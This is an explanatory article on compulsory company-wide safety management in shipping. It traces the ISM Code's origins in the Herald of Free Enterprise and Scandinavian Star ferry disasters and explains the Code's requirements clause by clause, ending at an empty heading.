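# Mandatory company-wide safety management systems: shipping, other high-hazard industries and AI developers

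## What is a safety management system, and what does it mean to certify a company?

A safety management system (SMS) is the set of documented arrangements a company uses to find hazards, control them, check that the controls work and correct failures. Many companies that do dangerous work run one by choice. In some industries, the law requires a company to prove to a government that its whole organisation, including head office, manages safety, and the company may have to stop operating if it cannot.

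Merchant shipping has the most complete regime of this kind. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets shipping rules, adopted the International Safety Management (ISM) Code in 1993. According to IMO's *Safety management and safety culture*, the Code became mandatory on 1 July 1998, when a new chapter of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) came into force. Airlines, railways, offshore oil operators and nuclear plants work under related rules. The same idea now comes up in the debate over how governments should regulate frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

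### Hazards, risks and controls

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as fuel under pressure or a heavy load on a crane. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A control is anything that reduces either, such as an alarm, a relief valve or a rule that two people check the pipework before pumping starts. *Managing for health and safety* (2013), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes risk assessment as an employer working out what could cause harm, whom it could harm and how, and what to do about it.

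One competent person can do that for one machine in an afternoon. It is harder for a company with thirty ships, because the people who write the procedures, the people who follow them and the people who pay for the equipment work in different places and may never meet. An SMS is meant to connect them. The IMO's ISM Code defines it as a "structured and documented system" that lets a company's staff carry out its safety and environmental policy.

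### The loop, and a valve left open

Management systems use different terms, but HSE traces most of them back to the cycle "plan, do, check, act". The company sets out its aims in a policy. Managers assign responsibilities, assess risks and write procedures. Staff report accidents, near misses and departures from the procedures. Auditors check what people actually do, and senior managers review the results. The company then corrects the problems it found by changing the procedures, and the cycle starts again.

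In a hypothetical case, a cargo ship is loading fuel in port. Two days earlier, an engineer opened a valve to drain a connecting pipe for a repair, and nobody closed the valve afterwards. Fuel is now running through that pipe into a tank that is almost full. A junior engineer happens to walk past the gauge, sees the level rising and stops the pump before any fuel spills onto the deck or into the sea.

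Whether anyone ashore hears of this depends on the policy. The written policy is a signed statement from top management that crews should report near misses and that nobody will suffer for doing so. If the same managers complain every time a ship leaves port late, the crew won't trust that statement, and the junior engineer will keep quiet.

The company assigns responsibilities by listing who is accountable for each task. In this example, the chief engineer is accountable for the fuel transfer and the second engineer for the position of the valves. Gaps in responsibility usually appear at handovers. Here, the repair team thought the fuelling team would check the pipe, and the fuelling team thought the repair team had put everything back.

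The risk assessment should contain an entry for overfilling a tank, with the likely consequences (a spill, possibly a fire) and the controls against it. Such entries go out of date. For example, if a shipyard added the connecting pipe last year and nobody updated the assessment, the valve will be missing from it. The usual remedy is "management of change", which means reassessing risks before altering equipment, staffing or methods. IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), written by four experts, recommended adding management of change to the Code.

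The assessment leads to procedures, in this case a checklist that names each valve and its correct position. A signature at the bottom is evidence, but not proof, that somebody checked the valves, and it is weaker evidence if the list has ninety items and the crew has ten minutes.

If the junior engineer does report the near miss, the office can investigate. But if the investigation stops at "engineer failed to close valve", the company will have learned almost nothing it can use. It needs to ask why two teams each relied on the other.

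Some months later, an auditor compares the ship's checklists with its pumping log and records a finding, supported by both documents, that the crew signed one checklist twenty minutes after pumping began. An auditor who only checked that every transfer had a checklist would miss this, which is why HSE warns that paperwork alone is a poor measure of performance.

In a management review, senior managers can compare reports from the whole fleet. If one ship reports an engineer's mistake and three others have reported something similar, the fault probably lies in the handover rules rather than with one careless engineer. Managers need to see these reports as well as the number of accidents, because an accident count of zero doesn't show them what to fix. The review should produce a decision with a budget and a date.

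The company might then fit position indicators to the valves, require a tag on any valve that a repair team opens, and rewrite the handover procedure. Or it might send every ship a circular urging greater care, which costs less but will probably change little. Either way, somebody has to check later whether the fix works, because otherwise the company could close the case while the hazard remains.

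At each of these steps, the documents can be in order even when the practice is not. According to HSE, any such system depends on the attitudes and behaviour of the people in it, and too much attention to formal documents draws effort away from controlling the risks. A government that makes the system compulsory faces this problem because documents are the easiest part of the system to check.

### Four things a regulator can approve

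A regulator who worries about that valve has several places to intervene.

| Object of approval | The regulator's question | In the valve case | What approval leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A piece of equipment | Does it meet its technical standard? | The valve, the gauge, the tank alarm | Whether anyone closes the valve |
| A person's competence | Can this individual do the job? | The engineer's licence | Whether the engineer has enough time, help and clear instructions |
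| A safety case for one installation | Is this installation acceptably safe for its stated use? | A fuel terminal's argument, with evidence, that an overflow is unlikely and that the site can contain one | The operator's other sites |
| The company's management | Does the organisation find and fix its own failures? | The report, the audit, the review and the new handover rule | Whether a particular valve is shut today |

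The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary standards for industry, makes a similar distinction, listing products, persons and systems among the things that an assessor can check against requirements. Safety cases are used mainly in offshore oil and a few other industries.

Approval of the company's management is the only one of the four aimed directly at head-office decisions about staffing, budgets and schedules, which affect every ship. It is also the furthest from the physical hazard, so shipping regulators use it in addition to the older approvals. Surveyors still examine hulls and engines, and engineers still need licences.

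### Prescriptive and goal-based rules

A prescriptive rule requires a specific action, such as fitting a high-level alarm to every fuel tank. An inspector can verify this in minutes, and the company knows exactly whether it complies. The rule works well for hazards that its drafters foresaw, but less well for those they didn't, such as a connecting pipe that a shipyard added later.

A goal-based rule sets the result and leaves the method to the company. The ISM Code is largely goal-based. It calls on a company to assess all identified risks and establish "appropriate safeguards", without listing what they are. IMO explains in the preamble that this is because no two shipping companies are the same and ships operate under widely different conditions. The expert panel that IMO commissioned adds that the Code treats the company as best placed to identify the risks of its own operations.

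The word "appropriate" is difficult to audit against because it requires judgement. An auditor can see whether a tank has an alarm, but can't tell by looking at the tank whether a checklist is an adequate safeguard for a particular ship, crew and route. Governments could reduce the need for judgement by giving auditors detailed criteria, but those criteria would in effect be prescriptive rules. IMO's *2023 Guidelines on Implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2023) advises governments to limit such criteria. If auditors look for set solutions, companies will adopt ones that others prepared and will find it harder to develop solutions that suit their own ships. IMO wants auditors to assess how effectively the system meets its objectives.

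Certification therefore depends heavily on one auditor's conclusion. IACS (2022), the association of the leading classification societies (private bodies that survey and certify ships), defines an auditor as someone with the training and authority "to conclude whether compliance has been achieved". IMO accordingly expects auditors to have at least five years' relevant experience and to complete at least four audits under supervision. Training reduces the differences between auditors, but two competent people can still disagree about the same checklist. The first recommendation of IMO's expert panel was to revise the official guidelines so that governments and companies interpret and apply the Code more uniformly.

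### Inspection, audit and who does them

Five parties matter in shipping.

- The company is the shipowner, or the manager or charterer that has taken over responsibility for operating the ship.
- The flag State is the country whose flag the ship flies, and its government answers for certifying both company and ship.
- A recognized organization, usually a classification society, audits and certifies on the flag State's behalf; in Australia, for instance, the maritime safety authority AMSA authorises such bodies to issue the certificates as well as conduct the audits.
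- The port State is the country whose port the ship visits, and its inspectors can detain a foreign ship that they find unsafe.
- The insurer covers damage to the ship or the owner's liability to others, and can make valid safety certificates a condition of cover.

An inspection compares a thing, such as a fire extinguisher in ISO's example, with a set of criteria at a given moment. Aboard the cargo ship, an inspector would look at the valve and test the alarm. Port State control consists mainly of inspections like this, and IMO's expert panel describes the result as a "snapshot" of the ship's compliance on the day.

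An auditor checks how the company makes sure that a valve is in the right position on days when no outsider is aboard. The evidence therefore differs from an inspector's. Under IMO guidelines, auditors rely on interviews and documents, and observe activities where necessary. An auditor might ask the second engineer to describe the last fuelling from memory, compare the account with the log, and then ask office staff what they did about a near-miss report. Audits and inspections also inform each other. Before planning an audit, the auditor reads port inspectors' reports on the company's ships, because the same defect on several ships suggests a problem ashore.

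The ISM Code calls for companies to carry out internal audits at least every twelve months, on board and ashore, using people who do not work in the area being audited, unless the company's size or nature makes that separation impracticable. In a firm with three ships, the auditor may well be checking a close colleague's work. The flag State or a recognized organization carries out the external audit, and IMO says that any body doing this work should keep its consultants separate from its certifiers.

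External auditors rely on companies' internal audits. Before a company gets its first full certificate, they look for records of its internal audits as part of the evidence that the system works. If those audits are a formality, the records are poor evidence. The expert panel was concerned enough about this to recommend further guidance on how companies should conduct internal audits.

### What the certificate means

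A shipping company receives a Document of Compliance (DOC), and each of its ships receives a Safety Management Certificate (SMC). IMO describes the DOC as evidence that the company is "capable of complying" with the Code, and the SMC as evidence that the ship "is complying" with it.

A full DOC therefore means only that auditors found the company's system conformed to the Code and saw evidence that it had been running for at least three months. The certificate covers only the types of ship named on it and lasts for up to five years if the company passes a yearly check.

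An ISM certificate is evidence about how a company is organised. It does not certify the condition of any ship or guarantee few accidents. IMO's guidelines state that an ISM audit neither duplicates nor replaces technical surveys, and that passing one does not relieve the company or the master of responsibility. In the same guidelines, IMO accepts that nobody can determine whether a system achieves the Code's general safety objectives, beyond determining whether it complies with the Code's requirements.

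Auditors also see only a sample of the evidence. At the yearly company audit, they should verify survey records for at least one ship of each type. If a company has twenty bulk carriers and no other ships, they could meet that minimum by checking one ship's records. The ships are also audited separately, but less often.

### How this differs from an ISO certificate

Many companies outside shipping have their management systems certified even though no law requires it. The best-known standards come from ISO. ISO 9001 covers quality, meaning whether a company reliably delivers what its customers expect, and ISO 45001 covers workers' health and safety. More than a million organisations in 189 countries use ISO 9001, according to ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*. The certification body DQS says the current edition came out on 16 September 2026 and expects certificates under the 2015 edition to remain valid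 until the end of September 2029. ISO 45001 dates from 2018, and DNV, another certifier, thinks a revision is likely in the second half of 2027.

The loop is much the same across management standards, and so are the skills needed to audit it. IMO even allows experience of auditing other management standards to count as equivalent to ISM audit experience.

ISO writes standards but does not certify companies. Independent certification bodies do that. Accreditation bodies vouch for certifiers' competence, but a certifier can operate without accreditation. ISO says that it has no authority to control certifiers and does not monitor them, whereas in shipping a flag State remains responsible for certificates that others issue in its name. A company can also follow ISO 45001 without seeking a certificate, as ISO points out, though a customer's contract or the law of a particular industry may require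 one. British workplace law requires employers to have arrangements for planning, controlling, monitoring and reviewing safety measures, but HSE tells them that the law does not require a formal management system.

The biggest difference is what happens when a company loses its certificate. A manufacturer that loses its ISO 9001 certificate may lose customers, but it can keep operating unless a law or licence requires certification. When a flag State withdraws a shipping company's DOC, the company's ships also lose their safety certificates, and ships that fall under the Code cannot lawfully trade without them.

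The ISM Code is mandatory, but it is not more demanding than ISO 9001 in every respect. The expert panel, working from the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, recommended updating the Code's treatment of senior managers' responsibility to match that standard and borrowing from it on management of change. ISO says the 2026 edition puts even more emphasis on leadership and accountability.

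## Why did shipping make company safety management compulsory?

For most of the twentieth century, the SOLAS convention regulated ships but not the companies that ran them. Governments adopted its first version in 1914, after the Titanic sank, with rules on lifeboats, construction and radio. In *The ISM Code*, Mendoza Garcia (2001) calls this the traditional approach, in which a ship counted as safe if its design, construction and equipment were safe.

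In 1982 two industry bodies, the International Chamber of Shipping and the International Shipping Federation, sent IMO a code of good management practice for shipping companies, but compliance was voluntary. Two ferry disasters, in 1987 and 1990, persuaded governments that voluntary guidance was not enough.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

The Herald of Free Enterprise was a British roll-on/roll-off (ro-ro) ferry, which vehicles boarded through large doors in the hull. It left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, with its bow doors open on the evening of 6 March 1987, carrying 459 passengers and 80 crew. Water rushed in, and the ship capsized about four minutes after it passed the outer breakwater. The accident killed 193 people, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015). The official inquiry's report, published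 that September, gives 188, the number of deaths confirmed by then.

The assistant boatswain, who normally closed the doors, had gone to his cabin for a break and fallen asleep, according to *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, an analysis by the UK P&I Club, a shipowners' insurer. The boatswain was working near the doors but did not think it was his job to close them. The chief officer apparently believed that the assistant boatswain had arrived, and left for his own departure station. He reported nothing to the captain on the bridge, and the captain did not ask.

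The company argued, correctly, that the accident would not have happened if the chief officer had stayed for the three minutes it took to close the doors. But its written procedures required the officer on watch to be on the bridge fifteen minutes before departure, when he might still be loading cargo. Captains of similar ships had already pointed out this conflict. The company's standing orders did not mention the doors, and crews regularly ignored a July 1984 directive that made an officer responsible for checking them.

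The company had also had warnings. In October 1983 the assistant boatswain of a similar ferry slept through the call to stations, and the ship left Dover with its bow and stern doors open. In all, the company's ferries had sailed with doors open at least five times before the Herald did. Managers heard about some of these incidents but did not tell the captains of their other ferries. In 1985 one captain asked for indicator panels so that the bridge could see whether the doors were shut, but managers turned him down.

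Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, blamed the captain, the chief officer and the assistant boatswain, but he placed the "underlying or cardinal faults" higher up in the company. Mendoza Garcia quotes his finding that the directors had not applied their minds to what orders they should give for the safety of their ships. He wrote that the company "was infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

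### What Britain proposed and IMO refused

*Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation* (Sharma, 2025) traces what happened next through IMO papers, from the weeks after the capsizing to 1994. Britain's first proposals were almost entirely technical, even though it told IMO that it had no evidence of a fundamental fault in the ship's design. It proposed SOLAS amendments on hull integrity, damage control and emergency lighting, and offered to pay for extra meetings to have the amendments ready in 1988. It also set aside a million pounds for research into the stability and safety of ro-ro ferries, and advised ferry owners to fit door warning lights on the bridge, much as the captain had asked two years earlier.

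IMO began to address how ships are managed in November 1987. Its Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, recognised human error as the biggest single cause of accidents at sea. In resolution A.596(15), it asked the Maritime Safety Committee to urgently write guidelines on how ro-ro passenger ferries should be managed on board and ashore.

Britain wanted binding rules as well. In December 1987 it proposed a new SOLAS chapter called "Operational Procedures – Role of Management Ashore". Each company would have to designate a person ashore to monitor the technical and safety side of its ships' operation. Ships would carry operating manuals, and under the accompanying draft guidelines each manual would name that person. The manual was not to reduce the master's authority to take any step needed for the ship's safety.

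The United States welcomed the proposal as the first to identify formally what managers ashore were responsible for. Both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to cover all ships. The Netherlands thought the industry should draft the guidelines for the manual and IMO should then review them.

Shipowners were less enthusiastic. INTERTANKO, which represents independent tanker owners, doubted that any new regulations on the subject were needed. The two bodies behind the 1982 code thought the draft management guidelines were too detailed. The Nordic countries also wanted a short text, so that it would suit companies with very different structures.

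In October 1988 an IMO working group rejected Britain's proposal that each shipping company designate a senior person, although Sweden, which chaired the group, supported it. The majority argued that companies differed so much that each should decide its own arrangements. The differences are real, but they are a poor reason to reject this rule, because each company would still have chosen whom to name and how to organise the work around that person.

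The Maritime Safety Committee then decided that the proposed SOLAS chapter was premature. In April 1989 it confirmed that the guidelines would not mention a designated person. Britain objected that someone ashore had to be clearly responsible for ferries carrying many passengers on intensive schedules. Canada and the international trade union confederation agreed, but the committee did not change its mind.

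Britain had meanwhile put the idea into its own law. Its Operations Book Regulations of 1988 required a shipowner to designate a person who knew how ships operate to monitor the safe and efficient operation of each ship. This person had to be given authority, resources and direct access to the owner, and had to be named in the ship's operations book. The regulations were part of the government's wider response to Sheen, which the transport secretary lists in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, as the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and eight sets of regulations.

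IMO's Assembly adopted the international guidelines in October 1989, as resolution A.647(16). They covered all ships, more than the Assembly had asked for two years earlier, but they were only recommendations. The five Nordic countries began a joint project to try out the guidelines and develop a model that companies could use. Another disaster happened before the project's results could have had much influence.

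### The Scandinavian Star

On the night of 6 April 1990, the ferry Scandinavian Star was sailing from Oslo to Frederikshavn in Denmark with 395 passengers and 97 crew. Two fires broke out in the early hours. The crew put out the first, but smoke from the second spread quickly through the cabins. According to Life in Norway's *New Investigation Into 1990 Scandinavian Star Ferry Fire*, 158 people died in the fire and another died of injuries weeks later.

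Somebody probably lit the fires aboard the ferry *Scandinavian Star* deliberately. Early investigations pointed to a truck driver who died on board, while a former investigator later accused members of the crew (Schuler, 2016). The disaster still supports regulating management, because a ferry company has to plan for fire whatever the cause, and this one had prepared badly. The Los Angeles Times (1991), reporting on the official inquiry, wrote that only about a third of the ship's alarms were loud enough to wake passengers. Rescuers found 99 of the dead in their cabins.

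The *Scandinavian Star* had entered service on the route only six days before the fire. Life in Norway's *Remembering the Scandinavian Star Ferry Disaster* reports that Danish investigators found decades later that part of the passenger accommodation had still been under renovation and that the new crew had not carried out the compulsory fire and lifeboat drills. The ship flew the Bahamian flag. Neither Denmark nor Norway inspected it in port before the fire, although both could have.

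The US Coast Guard had inspected the ship in Florida in January 1990 and certified it as safe. A different company then took it over, brought in a new crew and hurried it into service on another continent. The Coast Guard's inspectors could not have judged how well that company would prepare.

But the fire was also an argument for better inspections. An official Danish investigation concluded that the Danish Maritime Authority should not have let the ferry sail, according to the Nautilus Federation's *Calls for action following publication of damning Scandinavian Star report* (2022). An inspector in Frederikshavn who had asked about drills that week might have kept the ship in port, even without new rules on company management.

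### Why the second disaster changed governments' minds

Norway pursued both remedies. In May 1990, a month after the fire, it told the Maritime Safety Committee that it was stepping up port inspections and requiring passenger lists on longer voyages. After an internal review, it had also concluded that the 1989 guidelines should be mandatory.

Within days of the fire, Norway, Sweden and Denmark agreed to hold a joint independent inquiry, according to Danish parliamentary papers (Folketinget, 1991). The committee, chaired by the Norwegian supreme court judge Tore Schei, reported in January 1991. It recommended making the principles of the 1989 guidelines compulsory and having flag States verify that companies followed them. It also criticised how governments had responded to the Herald disaster. British officials had told the committee that other countries largely regarded the lessons as applying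 only to the UK.

The Nordic countries took these recommendations to IMO in May 1991, proposing a SOLAS chapter on "Management for the Safe Operation of Ships". Britain's earlier plan would have required a company to name a person and write a manual. The Nordic proposal added, for the first time in the negotiations, provisions for verifying that both the company and its ships' officers followed the safety management system in practice.

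They based the checking on the ISO 9000 series of quality standards. Many shipping companies were already adopting these standards, and the Nordic countries thought IMO's guidelines compared poorly with them. The Nordic countries' separate draft for revising the guidelines took independent assessment, internal audits and management reviews from ISO 9001 and ISO 9004. Mendoza Garcia dates the influence of ISO 9000 earlier, to resolution A.596(15) of 1987, which she describes as containing guidelines on that model. But the text she quotes is only a request for guidelines to be written. Sharma's later date is more convincing because it rests on the Nordic submission.

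The Schei committee had access to such a model. Its surviving files, listed by Norway's digital archive service, Digitalarkivet, include ISO 9000 guidelines on quality management for ship operation and material on the King's Cross underground fire in London. The list does not show how much the committee used them.

In November 1990, IMO's environment committee recommended considering mandatory management rules for oil tankers, including the designated person and operations book that Britain had proposed. Japan also backed the British amendments. It had written a voluntary code for passenger ship operators that included a "safe operation manager" ashore. When IMO revised its guidelines in October 1991, it added the designated person provision it had rejected two years earlier. The revised guidelines were meant as a stopgap while a working group prepared a full code and a SOLAS chapter to make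 the code binding.

The usual account, which the UK P&I Club repeats, is that the Herald was a major reason for the Code. Sharma does not dispute the Herald's significance, but he argues that the Scandinavian Star did more to shape the final rules, and that without it they could not have become mandatory. The timing supports his first point. Britain had been asking for a designated person and a binding SOLAS chapter since 1987 without getting either. Within eighteen months of the Scandinavian Star fire, IMO had accepted the designated person and was drafting the chapter.

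His second point is harder to establish, because committee papers record what governments proposed and agreed to, but only sometimes their reasons. The environment committee's interest in tankers and the spread of ISO 9000 might have led to mandatory rules eventually, though probably later. Much of the rules' content came from the response to the Herald, including the designated person and the guidelines that Norway wanted to make compulsory. The Scandinavian Star made a difference partly because there was already a text to enforce, and because it was difficult to treat bad ferry management as a British problem after a second disaster under another flag and in another country's waters.

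### The objections of Japan and Greece

By April 1992 a draft code existed, but governments still disagreed about whether it should be binding and which treaty could make it so. Japan and Greece, with support from others, argued that the code did not belong in SOLAS because the convention dealt exclusively with ships, not private shipping companies.

A ship is often registered in one country and run by a company based in another. Greece also questioned whether the country of registration, the flag State, could certify such a company, and thought that the government of the country where the company did business would have to do it. For example, Greece would audit the office of a company in Piraeus that ran ships under the flags of Panama and Liberia. Otherwise, Panama and Liberia would each have to assess how the company was run.

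In December 1992 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed that the Code should be voluntary for the time being, with the aim of making it mandatory step by step. The IMO secretariat then wrote a paper on the legal options. After discussing it, the working group recommended adding a new chapter IX to SOLAS and changing no other convention.

Amending SOLAS had a practical advantage over writing a new treaty. Mendoza Garcia explains that a new convention enters into force only after enough governments have accepted it. The 1974 version of SOLAS needed acceptance by 25 states with at least half the world's merchant tonnage, and did not enter into force until 1980. Amendments to SOLAS can go through "tacit acceptance", which means they take effect on a fixed date unless a set proportion of governments object beforehand. A government therefore could not delay chapter IX by doing nothing.

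Chapter IX deals with Japan's and Greece's first objection by tying the company's duties to its ships. Each ship must carry a copy of the company's Document of Compliance along with its own certificate. A flag State may have little power over an office abroad, but it decides whether the ship can keep its certificates.

The chapter resolves Greece's question about auditing by leaving responsibility with the flag State but letting it ask another SOLAS government to issue the certificate. The Greek authorities could therefore audit the company in Piraeus, but only if Panama asked them to. In 1995, IMO's Assembly recognised that flag States might need agreements with other governments about issuing certificates on their behalf.

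It also made the result depend heavily on the quality of the auditors. Before the chapter was adopted, Germany warned that the Code would lose much of its benefit unless the bodies doing the verifying and certifying were qualified. It wanted the chapter to require any organisation acting for a flag State to meet IMO's criteria. IACS, the association of classification societies, also asked for a reference to IMO's standards for such organisations.

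### Adoption and the starting dates

IMO's Assembly adopted the ISM Code in November 1993 as resolution A.741(18). A resolution does not bind governments as SOLAS does, so making the Code compulsory still required SOLAS chapter IX. A SOLAS conference was due in May 1994, and the working group wanted the chapter ready for it.

A group chaired by Denmark finished the text by correspondence. Eleven of the group's 23 countries and four of its eight organisations sent comments, mostly about which ships the chapter should cover and when. Denmark then submitted the draft straight to the conference. The Maritime Safety Committee had agreed in 1993 that the conference should consider the chapter, but it never discussed the final text, whereas other amendments at the same conference had gone through the committees as usual. The conference adopted chapter IX in May 1994. Sharma finds the speed astonishing,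 given how cautious the same governments had been a few years earlier.

The ISM Code was already ten months old when the ferry Estonia sank in the Baltic in September 1994 with the loss of more than 850 lives, and governments had adopted chapter IX that spring. The sinking therefore could not have prompted the Code, although people sometimes credit it with doing so. It did bring the Code into use sooner in Europe. In December 1995 the Council of the European Union adopted Regulation 3051/95, which required companies running regular ro-ro passenger services to or from Community ports to comply by 1 July 1996.

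Companies elsewhere had longer to prepare. Transport Canada's *Domestic Vessel Regulatory Oversight Programs* lists the SOLAS dates, which applied to ships on international voyages regardless of when they were built.

| Type of ship | Minimum size | Compliance required by |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger ships, including high-speed craft | None | 1 July 1998 |
| Oil and chemical tankers, gas carriers, bulk carriers, high-speed cargo craft | 500 gross tonnage | 1 July 1998 |
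| Other cargo ships and mobile offshore drilling units | 500 gross tonnage | 1 July 2002 |

Gross tonnage is a measure of a ship's internal volume. The first group included passenger ships, where the campaign for the rules had begun, and the oil tankers that had worried the environment committee. Companies that ran container ships or general cargo ships had eight years from the adoption of chapter IX to build a safety management system and get it certified.

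## What does the ISM Code require a company to do?

Part A of the ISM Code sets out a shipping company's duties in twelve sections, and Part B covers certification. IMO drafted almost every clause with the word "should", as in "the Company should establish procedures", but SOLAS chapter IX makes the clauses compulsory.

Few of the Code's requirements specify what a procedure has to contain, so flag States publish guidance on how they read the Code. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSIS 2 International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships* (2023) explains it clause by clause to British surveyors. The Maritime Authority of the Cayman Islands' *ISM Safety Management System Reviews* (2026) gives similar guidance to companies that want a Cayman certificate, because many had submitted manuals that stated good intentions but described little of the process for carrying them out.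 Neither document binds other flag States.

Auditors look for "objective evidence", which the Code defines as verifiable information or records based on observation, measurement or test. They can check the record of a fire drill or watch one themselves, but a manager's assurance that crews know the drill does not qualify.

### Who "the Company" is

The Code places its duties on "the Company", meaning the shipowner or whoever has taken over the ship's operation and agreed to take on all of the Code's duties. The Company is often a ship manager, a firm that runs ships for their owners. It can also be a bareboat charterer, which leases a ship without a crew and operates it as its own.

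The Code makes one party, the Company, responsible for all the duties it imposes. If an owner sets the timetable but hires one firm to supply the crew and another to maintain the engines, one of the three must be the Company. Otherwise, each could blame the other two after an accident. The Company may use contractors, but it has to check periodically that they are meeting the Company's obligations. According to the Cayman authority, a manager has the maintenance duties even if its contract leaves out technical management.

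If someone other than the owner operates the ship, the owner must report the operator's name and details to the flag State. An auditor can check this in the ship's Continuous Synopsis Record, which names the ISM manager.

The Code's definition of "company" works less well where the owner keeps control of the money. A manager may hold the certificate and still need the owner's approval to buy a pump. The Cayman authority therefore wants written safeguards wherever an owner keeps some financial or operational control. IMO's expert panel recommended updating the definition itself to reflect delegated and centralised management. The International Chamber of Shipping objected in *Proposals to improve the implementation of the ISM Code by Administrations* (2026) that other regulations use the same definition and would be affected by the change. It suggested repeating the existing words in IMO's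 guidelines instead, but this would not help managers who need the owner's approval to spend money.

### Objectives, risks and policy

The safety objectives in Section 1 require the Company to provide safe working practices, assess all identified risks and set up safeguards, and keep improving the safety skills of its staff. Its safety management system must also ensure compliance with mandatory rules and take account of guidance from IMO, flag States, classification societies and industry bodies. British surveyors do not treat that guidance as binding, but a company that decides against following it should have an alternative in place.

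The clause on risks covers only "identified" risks, so a company that doesn't look for risks could have fewer duties. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency addresses this by expecting the system to include a method for finding risks. Its auditors check a few risk assessments on board, chosen based on past accidents in the fleet or the work the crew is doing that day, and investigate further if those are poor.

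Section 2 requires the Company to have a safety and environmental policy that describes how it will achieve the Code's objectives, and to put that policy into effect at every level, ashore and afloat. Senior managers should endorse the policy. British auditors interview them to find out whether they are committed to it, and question randomly chosen junior staff about their part in the system. The Cayman authority wants the policy to name the posts responsible for carrying it out.

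### The designated person ashore

Section 3 requires the Company to document the responsibility and authority of everyone whose work affects safety, and how their roles relate. An organisation chart is enough, and the auditor can then ask the people on the chart whether they recognise it.

Section 4 requires every company to appoint a designated person ashore (DPA), the only shore post the Code makes mandatory. The DPA links the ship to the office and has "direct access to the highest level of management". The DPA monitors safety and pollution prevention in each ship's operation and must ensure that ships get adequate resources and support from shore. The company must give the DPA the means to do this.

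Direct access is meant for cases where a middle manager blocks a safety concern. A DPA at the company that ran the Herald of Free Enterprise could have taken the rejected request for door indicators past the managers to the directors.

Ordinary managers still run the safety system, and the DPA checks that they do. British surveyors may read the correspondence between the DPA and the board and look at the safety training budget to find out whether the DPA really has access to the board. If there is little correspondence, it is hard to tell whether nothing serious has come up or the DPA has learned not to write to the board.

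The Code gives the designated person ashore (DPA) no seat on the board, no power to spend money and no protection against dismissal. A company can also weaken the role by contracting it out to someone with many other clients. By default, the Cayman authority expects the DPA to work inside the company. It accepts an outside DPA only in writing, and only if the company shows a genuine reason, avoids conflicts of interest and sets out when its most senior managers expect the DPA to report to them.

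### The master's overriding authority

Section 5 requires the Company to define the master's (captain's) responsibility for applying the safety policy on board, motivating the crew to follow it, giving clear orders, checking that people carry them out and reporting weaknesses in the system to the office.

The Company must also state clearly in its safety management system that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility" to make decisions about safety and pollution prevention, and may ask the Company for help. For example, if a ferry is due to leave at six and the master thinks the weather is too bad, the master's decision not to sail stands.

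The British and Cayman authorities both describe the captain's authority as authority to depart from the safety management system "in time of crisis". The Code's own wording is broader and covers any decision about safety, including a routine one such as waiting ten minutes for a missing crew member. The difference matters because the Herald's captain faced no visible crisis when he left the berth.

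An auditor can easily check that the statement of the master's authority exists, but it is harder to establish whether masters believe it. The best evidence is probably a case where a master delayed a sailing, along with the office's written reply. The International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members insure shipowners' liabilities, advises company leaders as well as the DPA to support a master who has used this authority legitimately. However, the Code does not forbid a company from passing over that master for the next contract. According to IMO's *MSC 110th session*, the expert panel recommended strengthening masters' authority to escalate breaches of the Code and protecting those who do so.

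### Crew, operations and emergencies

Section 6 requires the Company to ensure that the master is qualified and knows its safety management system thoroughly. Each ship must have enough qualified and medically fit seafarers to run it safely, and they must be able to understand one another. The Company must also ensure that new crew learn their duties, and identify which instructions they need before the ship sails. The section addresses problems such as the Scandinavian Star's unprepared crew.

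Auditors can ask for training records, compare a sample of crew certificates with the company's database, and talk to a crew member who joined recently. The Cayman authority wants the company to brief the master on the safety management system in person and keep a record of the briefing. It does not accept a signed form saying the master has read the manual as evidence that the master knows the system.

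Section 7 requires the Company to establish procedures, with checklists where appropriate, for "key shipboard operations" and to assign the tasks to qualified people. The Company decides which operations are key, but British surveyors expect them to include at least port operations, preparation for sea, the voyage and arrival. The surveyors try to watch some of this work as well as read about it.

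Section 8 calls for the Company to identify possible emergencies on board, write procedures for responding to them and hold drills. The office has to be able to respond at any hour. Britain's list of possible emergencies includes steering failure and piracy, and the Cayman authority has added lithium fires. British surveyors should watch a drill when they audit a cargo ship. They can also ask for evidence that the company has tested its office staff, and will accept a real emergency in place of an exercise if the company kept and analysed records of it.

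### Reporting, maintenance and checking

Section 9 requires crews to report accidents, hazardous situations and non-conformities to the Company, which must investigate them and act to prevent a repeat. British surveyors count any departure from the Company's own procedures as a non-conformity, and expect the crew to record it and send it to the designated person ashore (DPA). A good way to test the system is to follow one report from the ship to the office and back, because crew members who never get an answer may stop reporting.

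Section 10, on maintenance, requires the Company to arrange regular inspections, correct faults and keep records. The Company must also identify equipment whose sudden failure could create a hazard, which the industry calls critical equipment, and take specific measures to make it reliable. These include regular tests of standby machinery, because a backup generator left unused for months may not start in an emergency. An auditor can compare the list of critical equipment with the test records.

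The Cayman authority wants a planned maintenance system on every ship and monthly reports on overdue work sent to the office. It refuses loose paper records because its auditors have found them unsystematic and incomplete. Maintenance is a weak point in many fleets. According to ABS's *Brief* (2026), a classification society's account of an IMO meeting, port authorities in the Tokyo agreement on ship inspection detained ships over maintenance 1,334 times in 2023, up from 725 in 2022. A change in the number or focus of inspections could explain part of that rise.

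Section 11 requires the Company to keep current documents wherever people need them, have any changes approved, and promptly remove old versions. The Company chooses the format. British surveyors are told to encourage short, simple manuals, since an overcomplicated system can make a ship less safe, but not to criticise a cumbersome system if the crew knows it well. An auditor can test the crew's knowledge by naming a task and asking a crew member to find the procedure.

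Section 12 requires the company to evaluate the whole system periodically, as well as carry out yearly internal audits. Managers must tell the people concerned what the audits found and correct the faults in good time. External auditors can ask for the minutes of management reviews and check whether each action is assigned to a named person.

### The bow doors as a procedure

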